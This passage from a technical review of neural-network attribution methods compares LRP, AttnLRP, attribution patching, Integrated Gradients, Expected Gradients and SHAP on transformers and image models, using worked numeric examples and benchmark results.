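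Skip connections carry relevance around most normalization layers. But GPT-2 and Llama 3 normalize once more just before they compute the logits, and no skip connection bypasses this step. The input times the gradient, taken at the input to this final normalization, sums to almost zero however large the logit is.

In attention, the weights multiply the values, and a product of two variable quantities has k = 2. The softmax complicates this further. If a token attends to two others with scores of 1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If their values are 2 and 0, the output is 1.46. The values times their gradients also sum to 1.46, but the queries and the keys each add 0.39, so the total is 2.25. If we change the score of 1 to −1, the output is 0.54 and the total is −0.25, which has the wrong sign.

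### Holding factors constant, or halving them

Ali and colleagues fixed both layers by treating part of the calculation as constant in the backward pass. In a normalization layer, they hold the standard deviation constant. The first entry of the normalized vector above is then (x1 − x2)/2, so the features receive 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the entry's value of 1. In attention, they hold the weights constant, so the values receive the full 1.46 and the queries and keys receive nothing. The scores therefore measure what the attended tokens contributed but omit the effect of choosing where to attend.

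AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also gives credit for this choice. It splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors, so in the attention example the values and the weights each receive 0.73. It then passes the weights' share through the softmax using the ordinary input times the gradient, and splits the result equally between the queries and keys, which get about 0.10 each. The remaining 0.53 is lost in the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by comparing it to a bias, because a softmax returns nonzero weights even when all its scores are zero.

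*Matryoshka attribution* lists the backward rules of AttnLRP and of relevance patching (RelP), a version of LRP that follows Ali and colleagues on attention:

| Operation | RelP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Standard deviation constant | Standard deviation constant |
| Activation function f(z) | Ratio f(z)/z constant | Ratio f(z)/z constant |
| Attention weights times values | Weights constant | Half to each |
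| Softmax | No relevance arrives | Ordinary gradient |
| Queries times keys | No relevance arrives | Half to each |
| Products in gated layers | Half to each | Half to each |

Arras and colleagues prove that multiplying the input by a modified gradient computes all these rules, as it does LRP-Z. For the halving rule, they replace a product a·b with 0.5·a·b plus a constant with the same value, which halves the gradient. They prove the same for the α = 1, β = 0 rule.

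This result is useful to programmers but does not put the methods in the product group, because any score for a nonzero feature can be written as the feature's value times some number. A method belongs in the group only if that number is close to the actual partial derivative, and for a transformer it often is not. In the normalization example, the modified gradient is (0.5, −0.5), while the true gradient is (0, 0).

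### A test on subject and verb

Arras and colleagues compared these methods on language models that had to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. The sentences came from Wikipedia, and each had at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. They used each method to attribute the difference between the logits of the two verb forms to the input tokens, and counted an attribution as correct if one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. They used about 28,500 sentences per model and scored only those where the model chose the right form.

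| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

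On GPT-2 small, the input times the gradient did slightly worse than random scores. Both LRP variants beat it by a wide margin on every model, so their token rankings must differ substantially from its ranking. ALTI-Logit, another method that holds the attention weights constant, did best on GPT-2, scoring 0.87 on the small model and 0.89 on XL. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method differed between model families.

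The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb form does so because of the subject. This is plausible, since the nouns between the subject and the verb suggest the wrong form, but other words can also show whether the subject is singular or plural. Two of the researchers, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, also helped develop AttnLRP.

### Attribution patching

Researchers who study the internals of language models often want to know which components, rather than which tokens, produced an output. They can find out by patching, which starts with running the model on an original prompt and on a counterfactual one, such as the same sentence with two names swapped. They then rerun the original prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the counterfactual run, and record how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component.

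Attribution patching estimates all these effects with one backward pass. The score of a component with activation h is

(h at the original − h at the counterfactual) · ∂f/∂h

with the derivative taken at the original prompt. This is the input times the gradient with two changes. The method uses internal activations in place of input features, and the counterfactual run takes the place of the zero baseline.

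The example network outputs 4 at both (3, 1) and (1, 2). Unit A's activation is 3 at the first input and 2 at the second, and unit B's is 2 and 0. The scores are (3 − 2) × 2 = 2 for A and (2 − 0) × (−1) = −2 for B. These scores exactly match the effects of patching each unit, because the output is linear in A and B. In a language model, later layers are not linear, so the scores can be poor estimates of these effects.

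*Matryoshka attribution*, published in September 2026, compares attribution patching with other methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark has 12 pairs of model and task, which combine four models (GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) with tasks such as arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which of two people received something. The components are attention heads, the input and MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks that process each token separately.

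The main measure, CPR, is how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains when all but the highest-scoring components are patched, averaged over different numbers of kept components. A random ranking gets about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because patching components that favour the wrong answer can make the preference stronger than in the full model. A second measure, compactness, is how often the model still prefers the right answer, with more weight given to small sets of kept components.

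The paper's own method, MAttr, learns a ranking by gradient descent. The first three columns of the table give CPR for the names task on two models and for a set of easy science questions. The last two give averages over all 12 pairs. The figures are from the validation set.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Science, Gemma 2 2B | Average CPR | Average compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
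| Input times gradient | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.22 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 1.40 | 1.88 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Expected Gradients | 1.54 | 1.80 | 1.45 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| MAttr | 1.83 | 2.22 | 2.14 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The input times the gradient was no better than random on several pairs. Patching components one at a time in the original run averaged about 1.15, so much of the shortfall comes from the linear estimate, not from patching itself. Expected Gradients, which here takes its baselines from the counterfactual prompts, used the same activation differences but evaluated the gradient at random points between the two prompts. This change alone raised the average from 0.46 to 1.31.

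AttnLRP reached almost the same average by changing the backward rules. The paper also found that the rankings from AttnLRP, Expected Gradients and direct patching resembled MAttr's, while those from the weaker gradient methods differed from MAttr's on the MLP blocks. Conservation is unlikely to explain AttnLRP's success here, because its scores multiply the modified gradient by a difference between two runs, and such scores need not sum to the logit. GIM did about as well, with 1.31. It uses the ordinary gradient of the activation functions, but softens the attention softmax in the backward pass so that the softmax's gradient is not close to zero.

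Propagating relevance through the queries and keys mattered much more in this benchmark than in the test on verbs. On GPT-2 small, LRP with constant attention weights slightly outperformed AttnLRP at finding the subject, but RelP was no better than random on the names task. One possible reason is that the benchmark scores attention heads, some of which matter mainly because they determine where later heads attend.

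The gap also depends on the size of the components. When the researchers ranked single neurons in the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B on eight grammar and arithmetic tasks, the average CPR was 1.49 for the input times the gradient, 1.47 for Expected Gradients and 1.63 for AttnLRP. On compactness, Expected Gradients scored 0.60, AttnLRP 0.54 and the input times the gradient 0.48. The input times the gradient is therefore a much better substitute for the other two methods for ranking neurons than for ranking whole blocks.

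## Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients as averages of the input times the gradient

The input times the gradient uses only the gradient at the input. Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients average the gradient at points between a baseline and the input. If the baseline is zero and the gradient is constant along the line from baseline to input, Integrated Gradients equals the input times the gradient. Expected Gradients usually uses a reference point other than zero, so it can differ from the input times the gradient even on a linear model.

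### Definition and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients to fix a flaw in using the gradient for attribution. They require a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. The gradient and the input times the gradient can both break this requirement, because both are zero where the model is flat at the input.

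Let x be the input, x′ the baseline and di = xi − x′i the difference in feature i. The points on the line between them are x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Let gi(α) be the partial derivative ∂f/∂xi at such a point. The score of feature i is

IGi = di · ∫₀¹ gi(α) dα

The integral is the average slope along the line.

To prove completeness, follow the output along the line and call it h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)). By the chain rule, h′(α) is the sum over all features of di · gi(α). Integrating h′ from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of the scores, so

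IG1 + … + IGn = f(x) − f(x′)

The proof needs a continuous f, which rules out decision trees but not ReLU networks.

On the example network, the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) passes through the points (3α, α). Unit A receives 4α − 1, so it is off for the first quarter of the line and on afterwards. Unit B receives 2α and is on throughout. The gradient is (−1, 1) in the first quarter and (1, 3) in the rest, which averages to (0.5, 2.5). Multiplying by the input differences, 3 and 1, gives scores of (1.5, 2.5), which sum to 4, the change in output.

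Software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points, the last of which is the input. With ten points, the attributions for the example network are (1.8, 2.6), which sum to 4.4 instead of 4. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is off. With m = 1, the only point is the input, and the result is the difference between the input and the baseline, times the gradient at the input. The input times the gradient is therefore a one-point estimate of Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

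Other paths from the baseline to the input also give complete scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the natural choice, partly because it treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four corrected sets of axioms that single out the method. These axioms justify the path but leave the choice of baseline to the user.

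Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) are equal everywhere, but at (3, 1), LRP without biases in the denominator gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. The objection does not apply to LRP-Z with biases in the denominator on ReLU networks, because there it equals the input times the gradient, which is (3, −1) for both.

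### The size of the gap

Integration by parts shows how far Integrated Gradients is from the one-point estimate. Since the derivative of α is 1,

∫₀¹ gi(α) dα = gi(1) − ∫₀¹ α · g′i(α) dα

Here gi(1) is the slope at the input. The chain rule turns g′i(α) into a sum of second derivatives, each multiplied by a difference dj. Multiplying by di and rearranging gives the gap:

di · ∂f/∂xi(x) − IGi = di · ∫₀¹ α · (sum over j of dj · ∂²f/∂xi∂xj) dα

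with the second derivatives taken at x′ + α(x − x′). Because of the factor α, a given amount of curvature matters more near the input than near the baseline.

The sum includes mixed derivatives, so Integrated Gradients can differ from the input times the gradient even if the model is linear in each feature separately. For f = x1 · x2 and a zero baseline, the input times the gradient gives each feature the full x1 · x2, while Integrated Gradients gives each half. AttnLRP also splits the product of two quantities equally between them.

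In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero except where a unit switches and the gradient jumps. The integral therefore becomes a sum over the switches, and each switch contributes α times the jump. In the example network, unit A switches on at α = 1/4 and raises both partial derivatives by 2. The gap is 3 × 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 for x1 and 1 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 for x2, which matches the difference between (3, 3) and (1.5, 2.5).

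The formula also shows that, for a smooth model, the gap between the two quantities shrinks with the square of the distance as the baseline moves towards the input. The scores usually shrink only in proportion to the distance, in which case the relative error goes to zero. But a baseline that nearly equals the input no longer represents the absence of its features, so this limit is of little practical use. With ordinary baselines, the two quantities agree exactly if the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. Otherwise, how closely they agree depends on the network.

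### Two cases of exact agreement

In a linear model the second derivatives are zero, so for any baseline Integrated Gradients equals the difference between the input and the baseline times the gradient. If the baseline is zero, this is the input times the gradient.

The other case is a ReLU network without biases, again with a zero baseline. Such a network satisfies f(αx) = α · f(x) for α > 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to xi gives α · ∂f/∂xi(αx) = α · ∂f/∂xi(x). The partial derivative is therefore the same at every point between zero and the input, so its average along that path equals its value at the input.

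Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved this as part of a more general result. If multiplying the input by α multiplies the output by α to the power k, with k at least 1, then Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals the input times the gradient, divided by k. They also trained three image networks on ImageNet, with and without biases, and measured the average relative difference between the two attributions.

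| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without biases | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG-16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The small differences without biases come from the numerical integration. With biases, the two attributions are far apart, including for VGG-16, which Adebayo and colleagues used for the randomization test on which the grouping is based. The measure compares the sizes of the scores, so the pixel rankings may still agree more closely than the scores do.

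A nonzero baseline breaks the agreement even without biases. If we remove the bias from the example network, the input times the gradient at (3, 1) is still (3, 3), and Integrated Gradients from zero now matches it. But from the baseline (0, 4), unit B switches on two thirds of the way along the line to the input. Integrated Gradients gives (5, −7), while the difference between the input and the baseline, times the gradient, gives (3, −9).

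### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show how much Integrated Gradients can differ from the input times the gradient. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input times the gradient is also zero. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so its average is 1/2 and Integrated Gradients gives 2 × 1/2 = 1, the entire change in output.

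A model that flattens out in this way is saturated. Early saturation can produce just as large a gap, despite the factor α in the gap formula. If the output rises linearly to 1 within the first 5% of the line and then stays flat, its slope with respect to α drops from 20 to zero at α = 0.05. The gap is then 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as before.

Image classifiers seem to saturate early. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a large image network, along the line from a black image to a photograph. The output for the correct class rises near the black image and then barely changes. Integrated Gradients is more useful than the gradient here because it captures the rise. However, most of the score comes from very dark copies of the photograph, which are unlike the network's training images.

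### Expected Gradients and its sampling algorithm

In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) wanted to control a model's attributions during training, for example by penalizing heat maps that vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. Integrated Gradients would have added dozens or hundreds of gradient computations to every training step. It also requires a baseline, which they think is often chosen arbitrarily.

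Expected Gradients is the average of Integrated Gradients over baselines x′ drawn from the data. Since the integral over α is itself an average, one can estimate both averages together:

1. Draw a baseline x′ from the training data and a number α between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
2. Compute the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′).
3. Multiply each partial derivative by xi − x′i.
4. Repeat and average the results.

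The scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines, as Erion and colleagues note and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives. With a finite number of samples, this holds only approximately.

Suppose the data for the example network consist of two baselines, (0, 0) and (2, 2). On the line from (2, 2) to (3, 1), both units are on and the gradient is always (1, 3). A single sample then has only three possible results:

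| Baseline | α | Gradient | Difference times gradient | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | below 1/4 | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) | 1/8 |
| (0, 0) | above 1/4 | (1, 3) | (3, 3) | 3/8 |
| (2, 2) | any | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 1/2 |

The probability-weighted average of the scores is (1.25, −0.25). The network outputs 0 at one baseline and 6 at the other, so the average baseline output is 3. The averaged scores sum to 1, which is the network's output at the input, 4, minus the average baseline output, 3.

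Single-sample results for x2 have a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the average of 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.28. The score of −0.25 is smaller than that in magnitude, so even the sign of the estimate would be uncertain. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for their heat maps, but they argue that one sample per example is enough during training because the errors average out over many steps.

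Hesse and colleagues tested attributions on AlexNet by blurring the lowest-scoring pixels first and recording how high the logit of the correct class stayed. Expected Gradients with one sample scored 4.92, compared with 7.57 for Integrated Gradients with 128 points and 3.68 for random scores. They also trained small networks on medical survey data, where Expected Gradients needed about 32 baselines to match the input times the gradient on a network without biases, and did slightly better with more. Based on their measurements on ResNet-50, training with 32 baselines would take about 130 times as long as training with the input times the gradient.

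In the version that *Matryoshka attribution* tested, with counterfactual prompts as baselines, each pair of prompts yields a random estimate of Integrated Gradients.

### Which product Expected Gradients approximates

For a linear model with weights wi, each baseline contributes wi · (xi − x′i). The average over baselines is wi · (xi − mean of feature i), which is the gradient times the feature's difference from its mean. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, that for a linear model, replacing absent features with random data has the same effect as replacing them with their means.

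If the average flat from the earlier example is the mean of the data, Expected Gradients again returns (60, 10), whereas the input times the gradient is (240, −20). More samples would not bring the two results closer, because the methods measure contributions from different reference points. They agree on every linear model only if each feature has a mean of zero, as it does after standardizing the columns of a table.

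On a nonlinear model, averaging over baselines is not the same as using the average baseline. The table shows this for the example network.

| Baseline | Difference times gradient at (3, 1) | Integrated Gradients | Sum of Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (1.5, 2.5) | 4 |
| (2, 2) | (1, −3) | (1, −3) | −2 |
| Both, averaged | (2, 0) | (1.25, −0.25), which is Expected Gradients | 1 |
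| (1, 1), their mean | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |

Expected Gradients differs from (2, 0) for two reasons. First, the slopes along the two lines average (0.75, 2.75) instead of (1, 3), which changes the product to (1.5, 0). Second, the slope and the difference vary together. For x1, the baseline with the larger difference has the smaller average slope. This covariance lowers each score by 0.25.

Expected Gradients approximates a product of a difference and a gradient, but the difference is from the data's mean rather than from zero. It belongs in the product group only if we allow this change of reference. In the example network, the plain input times the gradient is (3, 3), while Expected Gradients gives (1.25, −0.25), so the second scores differ even in sign.

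The same issue affects Integrated Gradients as Adebayo and colleagues used it, because their black baseline typically has the value −1, not 0. A dark pixel with the value −0.6 differs from this baseline by +0.4. So even if the slope were constant along the line, Integrated Gradients and the input times the gradient would have opposite signs at every pixel between black and mid-grey.

If the baselines are noisy copies of the input, Expected Gradients does not measure contributions. The input differs from a baseline x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ², by −ε, which averages to zero. On a linear model all the scores are therefore zero, while SmoothGrad times the input would give the flat its usual (240, −20). On a smooth nonlinear model, if we ignore the clipping of noisy pixels to valid values, Stein's lemma shows that the score of feature i is −σ² times a weighted average of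 ∂²f/∂xi², which is a measure of curvature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* nevertheless describes this variant as quite similar to SmoothGrad applied to the input times the gradient, and its formula omits the minus sign from −ε.

### What black images hide and what data baselines cost

Integrated Gradients gives no credit to a feature that equals its baseline value, just as the input times the gradient gives none to a feature that equals zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale". A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with parts of that colour. The article also gives the example of a model that correctly predicts danger for a patient whose blood sugar is 0. With a baseline of zero, blood sugar gets no credit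 for that prediction.

Other image baselines have problems of their own:

- An image whose pixels are as far as possible from the original has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original.
- A blurred copy removes detail in an intuitive way, but pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change and so may get low scores.
- Random noise matches some pixels by chance, which leaves artefacts unless one averages over many draws.

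Averaging over training images removes the blind spot for any one colour, and *FRInGe* (2026) adds that it makes the scores depend less on any single baseline. It also requires more gradients, because the scores converge more slowly than those of Integrated Gradients. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticizes Expected Gradients for often overestimating the importance of irrelevant background. This is plausible, because a photograph's background usually differs from those in other photographs, and any dependence of the model on the background along the lines between them then adds to the scores.

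Baselines drawn from the data can also contain what the scores are meant to explain. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a tumour classifier for microscope slides, which receives each slide as patches encoded as lists of numbers. A baseline of zeros may have an unintended meaning in this encoding, and the mean of the data often favours the more common class. Patches drawn at random can come from the same class as the slide, which makes the scores less informative. The paper therefore takes its baselines for tumour slides from slides without tumours. The resulting scores explain why the model distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue, which is narrower than explaining why it gave its output.

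### Recommendations and the evidence for them

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal. The second condition rules out a photograph that has been altered imperceptibly until its score for a class is zero, because its content would still leave traces in the attribution. They suggest a black image for image models and a zero embedding vector for text models. The zero vector is not a valid word, but they observe that unimportant words tend to have short vectors after training.

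Later recommendations conflict:

- Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, want a baseline on the decision boundary, where the model has no preference between classes, and close to real data. Their algorithm first samples points on the boundary and then picks one for each input.
- *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) disregards the output altogether. It lets users choose any baseline that suits their needs and prefers an all-zero image.

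The boundary rule suits a two-class classifier, where the scores sum to the logit. It is harder to apply to a network with a thousand classes, and a model that predicts a price has no decision boundary. Morasso and colleagues tested the rule only on synthetic data. The freer rule is easy to follow, but it lets two users get opposite scores for the same prediction, as happened with the age of the flat.

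Experiments have not settled the question. Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with Integrated Gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected Gradients scored better on 17 of them, mostly by small margins such as 3.73 to 3.67. The reported p-value of 0.000072 assumes that the measures are independent, but they all score the same attributions. The measures also replaced hidden features with means, resampled values or imputed ones, which favours a method that takes its baselines from data.

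*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found a similar dependence in tests on 1,000 photographs. When the test removed the highest-scoring pixels, training images and uniform noise were among the best baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The article does not name a best baseline.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* scored Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with a measure called DiffID, where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with a mean image and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The scores of the paper's own method, which replaces the straight line with a different path, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345.

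Sarpong and Commey recommend that every study report the reference it used. For images, this should include how the software encodes pixel values.

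## SHAP values and the two groups

A SHAP value is the amount of the model's output attributed to a feature, relative to a reference, so it is a contribution rather than a slope. On a linear model with independent features, it equals the gradient times the feature's difference from its mean. SHAP is therefore much closer to Expected Gradients than to the gradient.

### Shapley values, one order at a time

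Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The players join one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the total. This amount depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

In attribution, the players are the features and the total is the model's output. A feature that has not joined yet keeps its baseline value. The example network at (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, has only two orders:

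| Order | Output at each stage | Added by x1 | Added by x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 3 |
| x2, then x1 | 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The scores sum to 4 because every order takes the output from 0 at the baseline to its actual value of 4. They rank x1 first. Integrated Gradients from the same baseline gives (1.5, 2.5), which ranks x2 first, as the gradient does.

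With d features, the same average has the formula

φi = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S and i) − v(S))

Here v(S) is the output when only the features in S have joined, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in square brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used Shapley values to explain predictions before Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Lundberg and Lee argued that, for a given v, only Shapley values satisfy completeness, give zero to absent features and never lower a feature's score when its effect grows. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found a gap in the proof in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Scoring features by adding them in one fixed order also satisfies all three conditions, so uniqueness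 requires a further condition that interchangeable features get equal scores. Even then, the user still has to choose v.

### Filling in the absent features

The function v has to give an output for inputs with missing features, which most models cannot process. There are three common solutions:

- The baseline version gives every absent feature its value in one fixed reference input.
- The marginal version takes the absent values from a random training example and averages the output over many examples. Its scores are the average of the baseline version's scores over those examples.
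- The conditional version does the same, but only with examples that match the features already present.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version. To make it computable, they assume that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal version.

The difference is substantial for the flat from the earlier sections, which has 80 square metres and is 20 years old. The average flat has 60 square metres, is 30 years old and costs 200,000 euros. Suppose area and age are jointly normal with standard deviations of 20 square metres and 10 years and a correlation of −0.6, so that larger flats tend to be newer. A flat of 80 square metres then has an expected age of 24 years and an expected price of 266,000 euros. A 20-year-old flat has an expected area of 72 square metres and an expected price of 246,000 euros. The actual price of our flat is 270,000 euros.

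If area joins first, it adds 66 and age adds 4. If age joins first, it adds 46 and area adds 24. The table compares the averages with the other versions.

| How absent features are filled in | Score of area | Score of age |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 240 | −20 |
| Baseline of the average flat | 60 | 10 |
| Marginal | 60 | 10 |
| Conditional | 45 | 25 |

The conditional version gives age more credit because a low age suggests a large flat. It can also credit a feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, seven of which had a coefficient of zero. The conditional version gave each of those seven a nonzero score, and the baseline version gave them zero. They also point out that when data is so sparse that none of the input's values occurs elsewhere in the training data, the conditional version gives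 every feature the same score, whatever the model does.

The marginal version avoids both problems, but it mixes features from different examples. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that it therefore evaluates the model on inputs that are rare or absent in the data.

### KernelSHAP

The exact calculation needs the output for every set of features. With 50 image segments, that is more than 10^15 sets. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the scores from a sample of sets. Like binary LIME, it switches features on and off and fits a linear model to the switches, but it uses no penalty and a different weight:

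weight of a mask = (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

Here k is the number of features that are on, and C(d, k) is the number of masks with k features on. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off. The software therefore forces the linear model to match the output exactly at these two masks, which makes the scores complete.

On the example network, the other two masks have a weight of 1/2 each. Their outputs are 1 with only x1 on and 0 with only x2 on. KernelSHAP minimizes

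½ · (1 − φ1)² + ½ · (0 − φ2)², with φ1 + φ2 = 4

The solution makes both errors equal, so φ1 − 1 = φ2 and the scores are (2.5, 1.5), the Shapley values.

Binary LIME with equal weights also gave (2.5, 1.5), but with more than two features the methods usually differ. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, KernelSHAP gives each feature 1/3. Binary LIME gives each feature 1/4 with equal weights, and a value approaching 1 as its kernel narrows. *An Unexpected Unity among Methods for Interpreting Model Predictions* (2016) reports that replacing LIME's usual kernel with the Shapley kernel significantly changes how LIME divides nonlinear effects.

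### SHAP on a linear model

In a linear model with weights wi, switching feature i from its baseline value x′i to its actual value xi changes the output by wi · (xi − x′i), in every order. Averaged over the training examples, this is

φi = wi · (xi − mean of feature i)

This is the gradient multiplied by a difference, the same formula as for Expected Gradients. Lundberg and Lee derive it for independent features. The marginal version also gives this formula for dependent features, but the conditional version does not, as the flat example shows. The starting value in their corollary is also wrong. It is the model's constant, which for the flat gives 50 + 60 + 10 = 120. Starting from the average prediction gives the correct price, 200 + 60 + 10 = 270.

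For a linear model, dividing each score by the feature's difference from its mean recovers the gradient. For the flat, this gives 60/20 = 3 and 10/(−10) = −1. The division fails if a feature equals its mean, and it isn't enough to recover the gradient of a nonlinear model. On the example network with a zero baseline, it gives (0.83, 1.5), the same result as for binary LIME.

The baseline also has to approach the input. Each time a feature joins, it adds its difference from the baseline times the average slope over that step. If the baseline is close to the input, and the partial derivatives are continuous there, these slopes are close to the gradient. For example, the baseline (2.9, 0.9) gives scores of (0.1, 0.3), and dividing them by the differences of 0.1 gives exactly (1, 3). Without the division, the scores shrink to zero as the baseline approaches the input.

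SHAP normally takes its baselines from the training data and does not divide the scores, so it does not approximate the gradient. A change of unit confirms this, since measuring the flat's age in decades multiplies the slope by ten but leaves the SHAP scores at (60, 10). The scores also stay the same when age is counted from 30 years, which changes the input times the gradient, as long as the training data use the same encoding.

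### The best case for the 2020 placing

Adebayo and colleagues class SHAP with LIME as a surrogate approach, and KernelSHAP, the version they use in their experiments, fits a linear function. The coefficients of that function would approximate the gradient, as C-LIME's do, if it took the feature values as inputs and matched the model close to the input being explained.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) share this view of SHAP in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, which includes KernelSHAP among methods that approximate a model locally. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) goes further, stating that LIME and SHAP capture similar information to gradient-based methods. But it counts Integrated Gradients among those methods, so the remark doesn't show that SHAP belongs in the gradient group rather than the product group.

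The argument fails because KernelSHAP's linear function takes on/off variables as inputs, so each coefficient measures the effect of a whole feature. The fit isn't local either. A mask with only one feature on has the same weight as a mask with only one feature off, so KernelSHAP gives as much weight to the neighbourhood of the baseline as to that of the input. Swapping the input and the baseline only changes the sign of the Shapley values.

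With 50 segments, masks that hide one segment or all but one carry about 23% of KernelSHAP's total weight, and masks that hide between 20 and 30 carry about 10%. Most of image LIME's random masks fall in this middle range. KernelSHAP therefore gives more weight than LIME does to both nearly intact and nearly empty photographs, and it weights the two equally.

Completeness rules out the gradient in any case, because the flat's scores must sum to 70, the difference between its price and the average price, while its slopes sum to 2. The scores can equal the slopes if every feature differs from its baseline by one unit. In a linear model of on/off features, for example, an input with everything on and a baseline with everything off gives φi = wi. But the input times the gradient is then also wi, so we can't use this case to tell which group SHAP belongs to.

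### Edges and diagonals

With a single baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both multiply a feature's difference from the baseline by an average slope, but they take the average over different paths. If the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a box, Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal between them. SHAP changes the features one at a time, so it follows the edges, and it averages over every order of changing them.

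If the features do not interact, the model is a sum of functions fi(xi), each of a single feature. The slope for one feature then doesn't depend on the others, so an edge and the diagonal give the same result. Both methods give feature i the score fi(xi) − fi(x′i). Averaging over training examples preserves this equality, so marginal SHAP equals Expected Gradients. For tanh(x1) + 0.5·tanh(x2) at (3, 0.5) with a baseline of zero, both methods give (1.00, 0.23), the same scores as LRP-Z.

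The methods usually give different attributions when features interact, but not always. Sarpong and Commey show that for x1·x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, both methods give each feature 1/2. If the baseline is (1, 0), both give (0, 1), because x1 no longer changes. The methods also agree on sums of products in which no feature appears with a power above one.

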